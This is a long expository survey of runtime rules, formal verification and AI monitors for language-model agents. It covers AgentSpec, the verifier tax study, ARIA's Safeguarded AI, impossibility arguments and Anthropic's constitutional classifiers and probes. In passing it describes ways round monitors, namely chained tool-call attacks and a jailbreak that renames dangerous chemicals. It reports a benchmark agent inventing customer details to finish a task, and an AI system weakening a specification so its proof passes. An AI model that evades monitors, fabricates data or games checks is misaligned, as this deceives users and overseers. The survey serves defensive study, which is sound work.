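Shields need a model of the environment, and nobody has a finite model of an email account or the internet. Developers of language-model agents therefore mostly use a simpler method, in which another program checks a tool call, such as a bank transfer or a command that deletes a file, against a list of rules before the agent's software runs it.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. One of their examples concerns an agent that can transfer money:

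```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The first line names the rule. The trigger is the event that activates it, in this case any attempt to make a transfer. A trigger can also be a change in the agent's surroundings, such as a traffic light turning red, or the end of the task. The check lists conditions, and the rule takes effect only if all of them are true. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition here is that the recipient is not a family member. The last instruction determines what happens then. There are four general options:

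- stop the agent;
- ask the user whether to go ahead;
- carry out a different action fixed in advance;
- tell the language model which rule it has broken and have it plan again.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. AgentSpec intercepts the planned transfer before it reaches the bank. If Bob is the user's son, the condition is false and the transfer goes through, but if he is a new colleague, the agent pauses and asks the user.

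The rule is easy to read, but its behavior depends mostly on is_to_family_member, ordinary code that a developer has to supply. The rule does what the user would expect if that code compares account numbers, but if it compares first names, it treats anyone named Bob as the son. Similarly, a check for file deletion might search the agent's code for the usual delete command and miss a program that deletes files another way.

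### How well the rules worked

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave an agent that writes and runs code 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 types of risk. By the counts in their results, the agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333, or 79 percent. Their headline figure of "over 90%" presumably leaves out 58 programs in two categories, where the code the agent ran did not contain the relevant flaw. The rules flagged 91 percent of the remaining 364. Reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

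The rules appear to work even better for a simulated household robot. It carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous tasks in a category without rules, but none in any of the ten categories with them. Its success on harmless tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as suitable, prevented 96 accidents by itself. The rules also corrected a simulated car's behaviour in each of eight driving scenarios where it had broken a traffic law or got stuck.

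Speed is not a problem. Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the agents' tasks took 10 to 25 seconds. (Waiting for a user's answer takes longer, of course.)

The main limitation is that the researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks that they tested. The results show that the language can express useful rules and that a program can enforce them reliably, but not how many dangers a developer would anticipate, which matters more for an agent with access to a whole computer.

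### From a sentence to a formal rule

Writing rules by hand takes time and some expertise, so it is tempting to have a language model do it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun tried this with OpenAI's o1. Its rules caught 87 percent of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving faults. For the household robot, they report a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent, which would mean that almost every alarm was justified but 29 percent of the dangerous cases got through. (Elsewhere the paper calls 95.56 percent the share of risky cases caught, and the two descriptions can't both be right.)

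When asked for a rule against unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rule against heating unsuitable objects did not cover a kettle full of wine. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. All three rules are valid and run without an error message, but none matches what the person meant.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, identifies this as the field's main bottleneck. It cites Planetarium, a benchmark in which language models translate descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL, a standard formal language for such tasks. GPT-4o's output followed PDDL's grammar 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better, and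 the benchmark tests task descriptions rather than safety rules. The gap is still a warning, because a program can check grammar automatically but usually has nothing to check the meaning against.

Such a mistake could cause the water tank to overflow. If a translator leaves out "XXX open" in the fourth part of the rule, the formula requires the valve to stay open for only two seconds. A shield computed from this formula would allow the valve to open at 95 litres, since two seconds add at most 4 litres. If the real valve can't close for three seconds, the tank may overflow even though the shield was computed correctly.

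### Rules about several calls

Checking each call separately misses harm that comes from a combination of calls. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to email people outside the company, but it should not send such an email after reading a confidential file. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most current defences, including AgentSpec, test one call or one prompt at a time. It cites STAC, a collection of attacks that spread the harm over a chain of calls that each look harmless, and that succeed more than 90 percent of the time.

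Temporal logic needs an operator for the past to express the rule that an agent must not email anyone outside the company after reading a confidential file. To enforce this rule, a monitor only has to remember whether the agent has read such a file. It doesn't need a model of the world, because the rule depends only on what has already happened.

This logic is limited in what it can express. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts, gives the example of a cap on the rate of false alarms over a moving window of time. The basic logic can't calculate a rate, so such a rule needs either a clumsy encoding or a richer language that supports arithmetic. Some component must also decide which files count as confidential, and if that component is itself a language model, the logic is only as reliable as the model's answers.

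Unlike a shield, a monitor that looks only at the past also can't account for what the agent will need to do later. Suppose the agent must read a confidential contract and email a supplier about delivery dates. The monitor lets it read the contract, then blocks every email to the supplier. The agent could have finished the job by emailing the supplier first.

Some researchers have tried to restore look-ahead by learning a model from experience. ProbGuard, one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues review, records many runs of an agent and estimates how often each kind of situation leads to another. Like a probabilistic shield, it can then calculate the chance that the current run will end in a violation and step in when that chance gets too high. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent, and the agents still completed 80.4 percent of their tasks. Its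 estimates depend on the recorded runs, so it won't predict a kind of failure that never occurred in them.

### The verifier tax

An agent that can't do anything is safe, so the useful measure is how many tasks it completes without breaking a rule. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The agent must confirm a customer's identity before changing anything, get explicit consent before taking irreversible steps, and never make up data such as a customer number.

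The study compared three designs. In the first, a language model makes tool calls directly. The second adds a planning step and a verifier, which reviews each action before it runs. The third also gives the verifier the written rules. When the verifier rejects an action, the agent may revise it, but after three rejections the last version runs anyway. The verifier is the same language model with different instructions rather than a formal rule checker like AgentSpec, so it is closer to the AI monitors covered in a later section. The study ran each of 165 tasks three times for every combination of design and model, using two small open models, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

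The table compares the first design with the third. All figures are percentages of all tasks.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed within the rules, no verifier | Completed, verifier with rules | Completed within the rules, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
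| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

The verifier stopped 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5 percent of tasks ended both safely and successfully. Dantas and colleagues take this to mean that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. In one episode that fits this description fairly well, a customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task on the account.

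But that episode comes from the design without a verifier, so blocking can't have caused it. The table also doesn't show that blocking reduced safe success, which was between 0 and 2.6 percent without a verifier and the same or slightly higher with one. Episodes in which the verifier rejected something but nothing else went wrong succeeded 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.3 percent for episodes without any rejection or error.

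The 94 percent is also doubtful as a general figure, because it applies to one model in one domain, GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. In that setting, the third design completed 21.5 percent of tasks, but only 0.6 percent without a violation. If the verifier had an independent 94 percent chance of catching each attempt, an agent would need nearly 60 attempts per task for so many violations to get past it, but it had at most 45, three in each of 15 turns. The verifier and the later audit were probably counting different things.

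The processing overhead is better established. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text processing per task as the plain agent, though some of that went to the planning step. Sah and colleagues coined the term "verifier tax" for this overhead, and the review later used it for the gap between blocked actions and safe results.

They suggest a formal rule under which a program would check, before any call runs, that every customer or order number in it came from an earlier tool result. This check is simple to write and would have stopped the model from using an invented customer number. The postcode for John Doe is harder to check because a lookup by name has to start from something the customer typed, so the program would also have to search the customer's messages.

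There is also some evidence that blocking doesn't have to reduce task success. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that applies temporal rules while the model is writing a tool call and steers it towards a call that complies. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and task success rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. GPT-5 is a far stronger model than the two in the τ-bench study, so the difference between the studies' results may be due as much to the model as to the method.

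### How certain these figures are

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from High to Very Low. They rated seven of the nine Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They gave this rating to the translation rates, ProbGuard's results and the verifier tax, mostly because each is based on a single study in a narrow setting. They also gave it to the claim that rule enforcement achieves 100 percent compliance, which is based on AgentSpec and Agent-C.

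Two claims reached a Moderate rating: that none of 16 agents scored above 60 percent on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models write grammatically correct temporal logic more than 90 percent of the time. Even these ratings are fairly generous, because the review started every claim at High, while GRADE normally starts observational evidence at Low. The review advises readers who prefer the stricter convention to lower each rating by one level.

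## What a proof leaves open

In the water-tank example, one condition missing from a formula would let the tank overflow even though the program had computed the shield correctly. Other guarantees can fail similarly, because each holds only for the property someone wrote down, under certain assumptions about the environment, and for the exact object the verifier examined.

### How a correct proof can mislead

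Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also has this property. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

The assumptions about the surroundings can also be wrong. Proofs about software usually assume that a computer's memory keeps whatever the program stores in it. On some memory chips, though, an attacker can flip bits in one row by repeatedly reading the row next to it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.

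Finally, the program that runs may differ from the one the verifier examined. Developers often round a network's weights to make it smaller and faster. The three-ReLU network from the first section has weights of 100, −200 and 100, and its output is exactly 0 for every x from 0.6 to 1, so a verifier can prove it stays below 0.5 there. Suppose the developers then store each weight as a whole number of steps between −127 and 127, where 127 steps stand for 200. The weight 100 needs 63.5 steps, which rounds to 64, or about 100.8. The three terms no longer cancel, and at x = 1 the output is 0.77, which is above the 0.5 limit even though the proof is still correct for the original weights.

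Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, can cause a similar mismatch. Donaldson (2026) describes researchers' efforts to find bugs in the compiler for Dafny, a language designed for verified programs. If such a compiler silently produces wrong code, the proof about the source code no longer applies to the running program, and reviewing the source code won't reveal the error.

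### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and his 16 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, want developers to state all these assumptions openly. They propose that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. It would have three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
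- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the rate is now below 0.4 percent per decade, which they attribute to better theory. (Better materials presumably helped too.)

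Most of the network proofs described earlier lack a world model. To prove that two aircraft will not collide, for example, a verifier needs a description of how they fly and how they respond to the network's advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Each of the three components has its own scale, so Level 3 on one isn't equivalent to Level 3 on another.

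| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
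| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests with random variations |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, using internal states too |
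| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure, including full proofs |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

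"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" rates verifiers and safety specifications on separate scales, and it requires a verifier at Level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. A sound network verifier reaches Level 9 when it proves a property, but the properties it proves are mostly at Level 3 on the specification scale. A high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another, because even a perfect proof doesn't establish safety if it proves the wrong property.

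A proof can give a guarantee even if the world model is imperfect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts every 0.2 seconds takes 18,000 steps in an hour. The guarantee for that hour is about 98 percent if ε is one in a million, but about 17 percent if ε is one in ten thousand. The verifier can't calculate ε, so somebody has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system in use for signs that the model is inaccurate, with a trusted backup ready to take over.

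### Defining harm

Harm has no agreed formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost anything about the user's life. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

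A measurable substitute for harm might track it well until a system starts to optimise the substitute. If a hospital's AI system has to minimise complaints, it might make complaining harder. Developers could try to infer what people want from how they behave, but most kinds of data fit several explanations equally well, however much they collect. For example, a person who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts.

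Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many useful tasks don't need a general definition. A narrow specification is enough for a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or for a DNA synthesiser that can't make listed pathogens. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than one of its parts. For example, engineers can state that a self-driving car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what makes a group of pixels a pedestrian.

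This is a good reply for machines with a limited job, but it doesn't help much with a general-purpose assistant, whose users may ask about anything. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. That could save a lot of work, but current models are poor at translating plain language into formal rules, so people will probably still have to check the results.

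### Modelling people and biology

People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest a conservative model that lists everything a person might do without predicting what they will do, so the verifier has to check every case.

Such models can be very restrictive. Suppose a pedestrian on the kerb, 2 metres from a car's path, might run into it at 3 m/s at any moment. The pedestrian would reach the path in two thirds of a second. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, and without braking it travels 2v/3 metres before the pedestrian reaches its path. To be sure that it can either stop in time or get its front past the pedestrian first, v²/10 must be at most 2v/3, which limits its speed to 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h. Any delay in braking would lower this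 limit. The guarantee would cover a pedestrian who ran out without warning, but cars would have to slow to 24 km/h or less for everyone who stood that close to their path.

Biology is difficult for a different reason. Even a perfect model of physics couldn't predict whether a molecule is toxic without a detailed description of human cells, which has to come from experiments. A synthesiser can reliably reject sequences on a list, but guaranteeing that it will never make anything dangerous would require a model of how molecules cause disease.

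Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan the system might try. People might also be unable to read the AI system's own model. The paper's argument is more convincing when it says that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets other people challenge those assumptions.

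### ARIA's programme in 2026

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

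ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

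The programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

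ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims that include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. It has accepted further proposals on a rolling basis since September 2026, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million available per team, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will attack each verified system, which is a sensible check because attackers can look for weaknesses that the assumptions don't cover.

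HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, is a precedent for this work. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals (2026) cites HACMS as evidence that proofs can eliminate whole classes of faults in a system.

The programme now mostly uses AI to prove properties of software, which is easier than proving that an advanced AI system is safe. Its longer-term research still includes models of physical systems and certificates for neural controllers, but the programme ends in late 2027 and the gatekeeper remains largely untested. ARIA gave timing and politics as its reasons for changing course, so the change isn't evidence that the original idea was technically impossible.

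### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs used to take so much labour that few projects attempted them. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, the small operating-system core that HACMS used. It has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 for each line of code. After its developers added one feature, verifying seL4 again took about a person-year.

Donaldson says the leading language models of late 2025 were a step change for formal proof. With their help, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a widely used proof-checking system that was new to him. He also cites growing evidence that such models are good at repairing proofs after the code changes.

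The model doesn't have to be trustworthy for this to work, because a proof checker rejects any false step. A mistake by the model only wastes time and computing power. Donaldson is less optimistic about fully automatic verification, because a language model can't reduce the number of states that a verifier must cover.

The checker also doesn't check whether the theorem is the right one to prove. If an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, it could prove only that the sorting program's output is always in order, and deliver the program that returns nothing. Dalrymple notes in the ARIA interview that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the code must be correct in all cases, but this holds only if the AI system can't weaken the specification.

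Ammann expects human effort to shift towards reviewing specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. Donaldson recommends testing specifications as well as reading them, for example with random inputs. A reviewer could also ask an AI system for a case on which two versions of a specification disagree. For the sorting program, it might return the input (3, 1) with an empty output. The version that requires only ascending order accepts this output, while the version that also requires the output to contain the same items as the input rejects it, and the reviewer can see at once which version is right. This works only if someone has thought of the second version.

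Buyers also need to know that a supplier's proof applies to the product they received. Ammann lists this as an open problem, especially when the supplier wants to keep the details secret.

Donaldson's own ARIA-funded project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. Its specification is unusually clear, because a model's weights and the preceding text determine mathematically what the software should compute. But the proof would cover only this calculation, so if the model gives dangerous medical advice, the verified software will still deliver it.

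### Undecidability

Some researchers argue that proving AI safe is impossible in principle. They usually start from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do.

A similar argument works for safety rules. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program will ever delete a file. Take any program P that doesn't delete files itself, and build a new program that runs P and then deletes one. The new program deletes a file exactly when P stops. The checker could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

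*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to a machine far more capable than people. The paper describes a program that runs another, arbitrary program and then harms humans, so a perfect test for harm would again solve the halting problem. The argument assumes that the machine could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

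The argument is valid, but it applies only to a checker that must give the right answer for every possible system. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. A checker may also return "unknown", and its users can refuse to run any system it hasn't proved safe. That would exclude some safe systems, but excluding them isn't dangerous.

A fixed neural network is also much simpler than an arbitrary program. Splitting each ReLU in a network into its active and inactive cases settles any linear property on a bounded input region. The number of possible inputs is also finite on a real computer. A network with five 32-bit inputs has at most 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸. Checking them all is possible in principle but would take too long in practice. Donaldson makes the same distinction for software in general, where finite systems are decidable but their number of states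 usually grows exponentially with the number of components.

The argument matters more for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because it can then do whatever a general-purpose computer can. But builders can choose a design that doesn't require predicting what those programs will do. For example, if the operating system correctly denies the agent's software permission to delete files, the files are safe from deletion whatever programs the agent runs.

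### Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026) makes a different argument in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy.

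The theorem concerns any fixed, sound system of proof. For all sufficiently large n, such a system can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose it could. A short program could then go through all possible proofs until it found one of this form, and print the x in it. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the search, say 10,000, plus about 20 bits to write down n if n is a million. So a program of about 10,020 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million. This contradiction proves the theorem, which closely follows a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

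Hasan's theorem rules out a proof that x both complies and is complex. Chaitin's result already rules out proving that x is complex, and a safety engineer only needs to prove that x complies. So it doesn't follow, as Hasan concludes, that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity.

Suppose a policy limits a car's speed to 10 m/s, the input is a camera image with a million random values, and the output is 3 m/s. The encoded string is extremely complex, but a verifier can prove compliance just by comparing 3 with 10. More generally, if a program can calculate whether an output complies, the record of that calculation is a proof. Most of Hasan's examples, such as collision avoidance and minimum stopping distances, are policies of this kind once someone has written them as formulas.

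Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof of compliance to each output. This is a reasonable design, but it would not avoid the claimed limit, because if a compliant output had no proof in the system, nobody could attach one.

### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the broadest claim, that a safety-critical AI system is logically impossible. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task. Yao argues that teaching a network to be safe requires examples of every safety rule in every context, so developers would need the same list they can't write.

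The rules for doing a task safely are often easier to write down than the rules for doing it well, but Yao's argument treats them as equally hard. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Similarly, an engineer who can't describe good driving can still write down a car's braking distance and build a filter around it. Yao's argument is much stronger for safety rules such as "avoid harm", which nobody can specify.

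Yao adds five mathematical claims:

- safe systems make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems;
- checking safety is coNP-complete;
- nobody can collect enough examples of rare disasters;
- safety rules contain more information than a network can store;
- training for capability tends to work against safety.

The first result would matter if developers picked networks at random, but a constraint layer makes every setting of the weights satisfy the stated limit. The second is the counterpart of the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks and also concerns the worst case. Yao assumes an architecture that can represent any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, but a developer has to verify only the one network that training produced, and can train it to be easier to verify.

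Methods that learn safety from data have trouble with rare disasters because there are few examples to learn from. A proof doesn't need examples if someone can describe the disaster and the events leading up to it.

Yao also argues that the acceptable error rate falls towards zero as systems become more capable. Engineers often limit the frequency F of accidents that kill N people by a rule such as F·N ≤ k. With k = 0.01 per year, the rule allows an accident that kills ten people at most once in 1,000 years, and one that kills 1,000 at most once in 100,000 years. The limit becomes very strict as the possible damage grows, but it approaches zero only if that damage has no bound.

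Yao reported in June 2025 that a formal check of the main theorems in Lean was under way. Even if it succeeds, it will show only that the theorems follow from Yao's definitions, and someone will still have to judge whether those definitions describe real AI systems.

According to Yao, developers must limit what AI systems can do, accept a risk that nobody can rule out, or find an entirely new approach to safety. They can choose differently for different parts of a system. A delivery robot could use a large, unverified network to plan its route while a small, verified filter limits its speed near people. The filter would reduce the danger of a collision, but it would not stop the robot from delivering medicine to the wrong house.

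## How one AI system monitors another

A second AI system could stop a delivery robot from leaving medicine at the wrong house by comparing the number on the door with the address on the order. The monitor's developers can measure how often it is right, but they can't prove that it always is.

### AI Guardians

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed AI systems that monitor other AI systems, which they called AI Guardians. They gave three reasons why people could not monitor AI alone. First, AI systems may keep learning after release, so their behaviour can drift from what the programmers intended, and nobody can follow the changes in real time. Second, their workings are opaque, whether because companies keep them secret, most people lack the technical knowledge, or a system is too large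 even for its own programmers to understand. Third, they make many decisions without asking anyone. In *Keeping AI Legal* (2020), the Etzionis argue that auditors, inspectors and police also need the help of AI programs to keep AI within the law.

The 2016 article describes five roles for a guardian:

- An interrogator investigates failures, such as a series of crashes by one manufacturer's drones.
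- An auditor reviews decisions, such as those of hospital software that recommends treatments in intensive care.
- A monitor accompanies a system in use. In a self-driving car, it would check that the car hasn't learned to speed by copying other drivers.
- An enforcer acts on violations. If a military contractor ignored warnings about its weak computer security, the enforcer might alert the contractor's clients or suspend its clearance.
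- An ethics bot infers a person's values from past behaviour and passes them on to that person's devices, for example by telling financial software to invest only in socially responsible companies.

Most AI monitors in use today both monitor and enforce. The ethics bot, by contrast, guides a system instead of checking it.

The Etzionis thought a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees. They compared it to the circuit breaker in a house, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects, is quite reliable, and can be tripped by hand in an emergency. The comparison works well for a speed limit, because a circuit breaker also responds to one quantity, the current, and too much current is dangerous whatever the appliance. No such quantity separates a helpful chemistry answer from one that would help a poisoner, so a monitor for those answers needs to know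 some chemistry. The Etzionis allowed for this by requiring guardians to be capable enough that the systems they oversee can't outwit them. They also wanted people to have an off switch for the guardians, but that leaves open how anyone would know when to use it.

### Scores, thresholds and responses

Nearly all current monitors work in four steps:

1. The monitor reads some record of the other system, such as a user's request, the answer, the agent's actions, its chain of thought or the numbers inside its network.
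2. It computes a score, which is higher the more likely the record is to be harmful.
3. It compares the score with a threshold that the developers chose.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the surrounding software responds, for example by refusing the request, blocking one action or passing the case to a stronger monitor or a person.

The threshold determines how many harmful requests the monitor catches and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake. Suppose a monitor gives each of 10 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones a score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags nine of the harmful requests and 50 of the harmless ones, so its detection rate is 90 percent and its false alarm rate is 5 percent. With a threshold of 0.9, it flags six harmful requests and two harmless ones, so the detection rate falls to 60 percent and the false alarm rate to 0.2 percent.

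The better threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only triggers a second check, 50 false alarms use a little computing time, and the lower threshold makes sense. If a flag cuts off the user's answer, the developers will probably want the higher one.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

The simplest arrangement uses classifiers to check what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system, which protects a model against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past its safety training. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it may give recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. They then use the language model Claude to generate many requests and answers of each kind, translate some into other languages and rewrite others in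 the style of known jailbreaks. Finally, they train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. If someone discovers a new kind of attack, the developers can change the constitution and repeat the process.

In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, 86 percent succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4 percent against the model protected by classifiers. The classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7 percent. They also raised the refusal rate in real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled, but this increase was not statistically significant.

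This design is weak because one classifier checks only the request and the other checks only the answer. A user can tell the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavourings", and the answer will then look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request while the model is still writing the answer. This took 50 percent more compute, so they added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones, about 10 percent of the total, to the exchange classifier. In the final version, a probe (explained below) does the screening.

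The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Relative cost of monitoring | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
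| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version requires roughly 1 percent extra computing, down from 23.7 percent in 2025.

The same announcement says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but those two rates come from different samples. In Cunningham and colleagues' table comparing the designs on production traffic, refusals fell by only about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

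The gain in robustness is also less certain than the vulnerability rates suggest, because the vulnerability counts are small. If the final version were no better than the original design, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none.

### Probes on internal activations

While a language model processes a piece of text, its layers compute long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

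p = σ(w·a + b),

where a is the list of activations at the current token, w and b are weights found by training, and σ is the sigmoid function. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For a model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

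A single token can produce a high score by accident, so the training procedure averages the weighted sums over 16 tokens before applying the sigmoid. Suppose 15 tokens have a sum of −2 and one has a sum of 10. The token with a sum of 10 would give a probability above 99.9 percent on its own, but the average over all 16 is −1.25, which gives 22 percent.

The probe has to give a score at every token so that it can stop an answer partway through, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two conversations begin with the same harmless question about chemistry and only one turns into a request for a weapon, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50 percent throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position's error by exp(z), where z is the averaged sum at that position, and divide by the total of these weights. If z is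 −3 at one position and 3 at another, the second gets 99.8 percent of the weight. The probe can thus give the harmless beginning of a harmful conversation a low score with almost no penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation.

The best probe missed about 1.4 percent of a fixed collection of past attacks at a threshold that flagged 0.1 percent of ordinary chats. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from a small language model, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The attacks were not designed to fool a probe, so it may miss more attacks from someone who knows it is there.

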